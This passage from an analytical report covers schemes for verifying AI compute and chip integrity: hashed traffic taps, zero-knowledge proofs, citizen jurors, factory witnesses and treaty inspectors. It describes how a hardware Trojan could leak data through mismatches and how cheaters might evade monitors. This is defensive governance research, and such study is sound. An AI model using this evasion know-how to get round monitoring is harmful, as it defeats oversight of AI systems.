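3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the matching data. The prover can't substitute other data, because its hashes would be different.
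4. The data goes into an isolated set of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover trusts one group of these computers, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. Each group checks the hashes, reruns the AI calculation and looks for a breach of the rules. A result leaves only if all the groups agree on it.

A Trojan in one group could not release a false result, because the other groups' results would not match it. It could still be designed to cause mismatches, each of which could leak one bit of information. The two states would therefore agree in advance on how many mismatches to tolerate.

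Both sides have to inspect the parts that direct the signals, but these parts have no digital logic in which to hide a Trojan. A simple fibre splitter, for example, is strands of glass fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

The design depends on physical security, because a prover who could run an extra cable around a tap could hide any amount of work. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio and sound signals. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts at random, but would not need to examine transistors. The prover could guard against corrupt inspectors by insisting on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Other proposals would involve citizen jurors.

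Cankaya expects the risk of exposure to deter cheating, since a cheating state would have to evade detection every time. However, a software bug or a random memory error could also cause a mismatched hash. If the accused state can plausibly blame a malfunction, the threat of detection is a much weaker deterrent. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on an investigation procedure beforehand but does not specify one.

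### Cost and performance

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system, so its real cost is unknown. The estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from users' requests, and nobody has published measurements to confirm this.

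Training is harder to monitor than answering users. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, and filtering the links between them would slow the training. The verifier could instead put the taps around the whole cluster, but would then see less of what happens inside. An optional check fills the servers' memory with random data to prove that it holds nothing else. This would take a group of servers out of use for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included their solid-state drives.

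Rerunning a calculation exactly is also difficult, because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. The prover would have to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has shown on a small language model that software can reproduce the rounding, but has not yet made that software efficient.

Some of the equipment also needs development. The design would probably require a traffic filter with its rules fixed in an FPGA's circuitry, which nobody has yet built. Power-line filters stop data from leaking through the electricity supply, but companies make the best ones in small numbers and mostly by hand.

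Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. They let the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. In one test, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that in a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, 100 GPUs used only for producing proofs could cover a sample of about 11,000 requests daily. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

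That still leaves room for about 4.8 million forbidden requests a day. A cheater who made a tenth as many would have about a 26% chance of being caught on a given day, and about a 95% chance over ten days. The sample would therefore probably expose a sustained programme but could easily miss a few important requests. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the computing needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly as it has on smaller models. Nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside these proofs.

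## Should outsiders witness chip fabrication and data-centre access?

Most of the oversight described so far requires people to trust whoever runs it, whether that is a chip maker, a data-centre operator or a single government. To avoid this, Cankaya proposes a system in which rivals don't need a chip they all trust. Another approach is to let people who don't work for the maker, the operator or the government watch the work.

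### Citizen-witnesses in the factory

The Trustless Computing Association, founded by the activist and entrepreneur Rufo Guerreschi, has published a detailed proposal of this kind, which grew out of a 2015 application for EU research money. The current version, *Trustless Computing Paradigms*, rejects unverified trust in any organisation, technology or person. It argues that security ultimately depends on procedures that a moderately informed citizen can judge, as voters judge how an election is run. The association says Guerreschi also founded a related company, TRUSTLESS.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the scheme's success.

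The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Fab* proposes that five randomly chosen citizen-witnesses and two trained technicians attend the critical phases of chip fabrication, which the association puts at six to eight. The foundry would make all the chips in one continuous batch over a few days or weeks. The technicians would install their own sensors and copy the data from the foundry's quality-control sensors. This would avoid altering the foundry's equipment and make it easier to move the scheme to another foundry.

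Those staffing numbers are uncertain. Elsewhere *TCCB Fab* calls for about three technicians per shift, day and night, plus at least five randomly chosen users and four elected ones. It also says that even a small foundry has 800 or more processes, including dozens where nobody could detect a malicious change afterwards. A phase may include several processes, but watching dozens of them would take far more people than watching six.

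The association argues that money is better spent on witnesses than on a new foundry. It estimates that a foundry costs €200 million for very old technology and €4 billion for the latest, though the newest foundries now cost several times that. Owning a foundry would also not remove the need to check what happens inside it. This reasoning is sound, but *TCCB Fab* does not say how much the witnesses, technicians and sensors would cost.

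### Citizen-jurors at the data-centre door

The association would keep sensitive data and keys in dedicated rooms in three countries, at least one of them outside the others' military or intelligence alliances. Nobody could administer the machines remotely. To enter a room, a person would need the approval of at least five randomly selected local citizens, who would have to be present along with two system administrators and a lawyer. The citizens could record anything and ask for a copy of all the code before and after each session. In a case of extreme abuse, a large enough majority of them could start a "scorched earth procedure" that physically destroys the keys and data in that room.

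The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Cloud* describes a slightly different arrangement, with four sites in four countries. Every three months, the organisers choose 15 citizens at random as jurors and instruct them. When someone needs to enter, the organisers call ten of the 15 at random and start as soon as five arrive.

The plan for the keys needs more work, because a simple three-way split can't meet both of its goals. In the three-country version, attackers who took over one room would get only a third of the keys and have to succeed in the other two countries as well. But the data is also supposed to remain available if jurors destroy one room. If recovery takes all three pieces, destroying one room locks everybody out permanently. If it takes any two, attackers need to take over only two rooms.

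The proposed witnessing of chip fabrication and data-centre access has not had a real trial. In October 2024 the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* still described the body that would certify chips and hosting rooms as a proposal. The association had launched the initiative in 2021, built a proof-of-concept mobile device and reported interest from nine states. It did not report certifying any chip, foundry or hosting room. The company's pitch on Startup.Network mentions an early engineering prototype and a device that simulates the user's experience.

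Citizens' juries exist for other purposes. Eurac Research's *Citizens' Juries* describes five that a research project held across Europe in 2023 to deliberate on policy. These juries are evidence that organisers can recruit and brief ordinary people, but not that those people could guard a server room.

### How much protection five jurors give

Suppose an attacker can corrupt 10% of the people in the pool, and the organisers draw five jurors at random. If all five must approve an entry, the attacker needs all of them to be corrupt:

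0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

A leak needs only one corrupt juror, and the chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

| What the attacker wants | Corrupt jurors needed | If 10% of the pool is corrupt | If 30% is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised entry | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 410 |
| Destruction of the room's keys, if four votes are enough | 4 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 32 |
| A leak, or a veto of a legitimate entry | 1 | 41% | 83% |

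Unanimous approval therefore guards against unauthorised entry much better than against leaks, and it lets any one juror obstruct necessary work. Organisers could reduce leaks by limiting what jurors see, but that is harder when jurors have the right to record everything, and jurors who saw very little would be poor witnesses.

Starting as soon as five of the ten jurors arrive weakens the protection, because an attacker can tell corrupt jurors to hurry. If they always arrive first, an unauthorised entry requires five corrupt people out of the ten called, rather than five out of five. The chance of that is about 1 in 610, which is more than 160 times higher than the chance of five out of five. The chance that a corrupt juror is in the room also rises, from 41% to 65%. The organisers could fix this by waiting for all ten and then drawing five by lot.

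The calculation also assumes that the jurors are corrupted independently. All five live in the same country, whose government could threaten or persuade the whole group. If there is a 1% chance that it tries and succeeds, the chance of an unauthorised entry is at least 1%, however carefully the organisers draw the names. Using rooms in rival countries is a better defence against this than adding jurors. With the same 1% risk in each of three countries, and no cooperation between their governments, the chance of losing all three rooms is about one in a million. That figure applies only to data that nobody can recover without access to all three rooms.

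Even a perfect jury would be impractical for a whole AI data centre. If a site made 20 one-hour repairs a day, with five jurors at each, the jurors would spend a combined 100 hours a day watching, not counting travel or waiting. The scheme makes more sense for a small room that people rarely enter, such as one that holds encryption keys. Since 2023 the association has prioritised the control systems of critical AI over communications devices.

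### Expert inspectors from a neutral authority

Oxford researchers Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose a more conventional kind of outsider in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They set out a threat model covering design through manufacturing and identify the attacks with the greatest impact. They conclude that no existing countermeasure is sufficient alone, so they recommend several layers of defence, with the strongest assurance for the most critical chips and for the stages where a successful attack would do the most harm.

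A data centre, for example, might put the chip that protects its master keys in the top tier. Outside inspectors would watch technicians load secrets onto the chip, and a laboratory would compare randomly chosen samples with the layout file. AI accelerators might get audits and less sampling, while simple temperature sensors would get only routine tests. Tiers based on importance would send a critical chip to the laboratory even if it had passed every quick test, unlike the screening filter that Thummala and colleagues propose.

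Neutral third-party verification authorities would do the checks, and companies would share data with them in ways that preserve privacy. Ilhan and colleagues hope this could overcome the industry's secrecy and work even between geopolitical rivals.

The foundry could share such data by adapting the hash checks that Cankaya proposes for network traffic, sending the authority only hashes of each day's production measurements. Later spot checks would expose any measurements that the foundry had changed after sending the hashes, but not any that were false from the start, so the authority would also need its own sensors or finished chips to test.

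Setting up a neutral authority means trusting the people who appoint its inspectors. Rival governments could each nominate some of the inspectors and require every inspector to sign the result, but any one government could then block approval. The Trustless Computing Association faces a similar problem with membership. It would welcome the United States, China and Israel but suspend their applications until all three have applied. This stops one of them from dominating the body early on, but it also lets any one of them keep the other two out by not applying. A body without the United States and China would have little influence over AI chips.

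### Can a witness see a change too small to see?

The most obvious objection to factory witnesses is that they can't see transistors with the naked eye, and wafers spend much of their time inside closed machines. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya adds that changes in doping are nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. That slightly overstates the difficulty, since Sugawara's team did detect such changes with it, but a person in a cleanroom certainly couldn't.

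More witnesses help only if each has a reasonable chance of noticing a malicious step. Suppose 10% of witnesses are corrupt and each honest one independently has a 1% chance of recognising such a step. Five witnesses would then catch it only about 4% of the time. If each honest witness had a 50% chance, the five would catch it about 95% of the time.

Witnesses are therefore better suited to watching people than to inspecting chips. They could confirm which layout file the staff loaded, whether the masks came out of sealed containers, and whether anyone changed a machine's settings by hand. They could also watch for an insider copying keys during loading. The association would go further and have workers assemble and program its devices behind glass walls on busy streets.

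Instruments could help detect changes that people can't see. The patent *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding malicious circuits and swapped or added masks. It compares a three-dimensional image of the chip built from the layout file with another built from measurements taken during production. A patent is not evidence that a method works reliably in a busy foundry, and whoever controls the measuring equipment could still falsify its data.

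American policy has also moved towards measurement. U.S. Air Force slides quote a congressional committee's view that measurable evidence of assurance is more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted foundries. With such evidence, the committee reasons, commercial factories could make military designs in high volume without classified buildings or cleared staff. The association wants to exceed the standard set by the trusted-foundry programme.

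Outsiders could also test finished chips instead of witnessing their fabrication. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop for cryptography researchers, explores a "decentralised quality assurance protocol" that would not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. The notes assume that any useful analysis destroys the chip.

A tester could lie, perhaps to damage a competitor, and nobody could check the claim on the same chip because testing destroys it. If the layout file or a mask had been changed, every chip in the batch would contain the change, so a second laboratory could test another one. If only a few chips had been altered, an honest laboratory might be unable to prove its finding. Witnesses could help by selecting the samples, recording their numbers and following them to the laboratory, none of which requires knowledge of transistors.

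### Trade secrets and the risk from visitors

Foundries keep strangers out for a good commercial reason: their process settings are worth a great deal to competitors. The association wants witnesses to document production publicly with photographs and videos, so it proposes using only foundries that agree to this. It gives LFoundry in Italy as an example, and accepts that the choice may be limited to older factories with simpler processes. Such factories could suit a small chip for guarding keys, but not the processors and accelerators in a modern AI data centre.

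Confidential inspection is more realistic at an advanced foundry, and the industry already accepts some of it. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists site certification as a service, in which outside evaluators assess the security of places where companies develop or make products. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes independent validation as one of the pillars of reliable records about a chip's origin. Inspectors who sign a confidentiality agreement, leave their cameras outside and report only whether the site passed would reveal much less than a public video, but the public would have to trust them.

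The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a verification scheme suited to road-traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A leading foundry's recipe for its newest process is probably closer to the Coca-Cola formula than to traffic data, so it may also be too valuable for such a scheme.

Outside witnesses can also add to the security risk they are meant to reduce. In SEMI's *Securing Fab Data from IP Protection to Vendor Governance*, the research organisation NY CREATES says vendor access is one of a factory's highest-risk points, because vendors often need special privileges to maintain or repair equipment. A security specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* describes great concern about subcontractors and the subcontractors they hire.

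Witnesses would need fewer privileges than a repair engineer, since they only have to watch. Most could sit in a monitoring room, so they wouldn't bring dust into the cleanroom. The added sensors are a greater concern because a spy could tamper with one to steal the foundry's data, and a copied data feed is another connection to protect. The association wants this equipment kept off other networks as far as possible. The foundry should also be allowed to inspect it before installation and after removal.

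### The proposal's own way in

The hosting rooms are meant both to keep intruders out and to let governments obtain users' data lawfully. *TCCB Cloud* requires providers to save partial, temporary encryption keys in the rooms every day, so the means of access would exist before any government requested access.

For a local request, the jury and a lawyer would check that the order is authentic and follows due process, but would not weigh the evidence behind it. A foreign request would go to a board of 15 experts in fields such as international law and civil rights, who would examine the evidence. The association admits that some rooms would have to obey executive decisions that no court had meaningfully reviewed. For communications between senior officials, a host state could replace the randomly selected jurors with people of its choice, such as five members of a ruling royal family.

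The association argues that powerful states secretly weaken all computer technology because they have no acceptable way to investigate crimes and threats. It says an open procedure with strict safeguards would reduce their motive to add hidden backdoors. That might be true for ordinary police work, but a state that wants to spy on a foreign minister or its own opposition doesn't want a jury to know, so it would still have a reason to seek a hidden way in.

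Users would know about this procedure, but it creates a store of keys that is worth attacking, and the jury calculation gives some idea of the risk. An AI company could avoid this problem by adopting the entry rules without the key store, since jurors can approve a repair without anyone keeping copies of users' keys.

*TCCB Fab* contains a related contradiction. It suggests that if criminals or hostile groups copied its published designs, state intelligence agencies could insert vulnerabilities into the chips those groups order. The same agencies could try this on certified chips. The paper therefore relies on witnesses to stop an attack that it assumes would succeed elsewhere. If its other safeguards are too weak, the association would also consider keeping some hardware designs unpublished, which would give independent experts less to check.

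### Could treaty inspectors do the job?

Governments may also end up sending inspectors to chip factories to stop countries from building up AI computing power in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring the production of AI chips for this purpose, including their memory, packaging, testing and assembly into servers. These inspectors would be counting chips rather than looking for Trojans, but they would be in the right buildings to witness key loading or take sample chips.

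So few buildings are involved that outside witnessing is plausible. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers new AI chips much easier to track than those already sold, because few facilities make them. It warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more places, and that states are more likely to refuse verification as its political drawbacks grow.

Some proposed treaties would depend on chips being made without tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an approach that uses security features built into AI chips during manufacture to help verify their owner's compliance. A government that controlled the foundry could alter those features so that its chips reported only permitted work. Its rivals would therefore need evidence of how the chips were made before they could rely on the reports.

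Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. They find that several possible agreements are roughly as verifiable as similar past agreements on sensitive information and dual-use resources. Nuclear inspection is the natural comparison. Inspectors use seals, cameras and site visits to make cheating likely to be noticed, not physically impossible. That is a reasonable standard for controlling entry to a data centre or protecting sample chips from tampering. The comparison is weaker for the silicon itself, because an inspector can check uranium against the records by weighing it, but weighing a chip doesn't show whether it has been altered.

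Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification can't physically stop anyone from breaking the rules, so it must be backed by a threat such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. Likewise, a witness who sees a technician swap a mask can do little unless the customer has agreed in advance to reject the batch.
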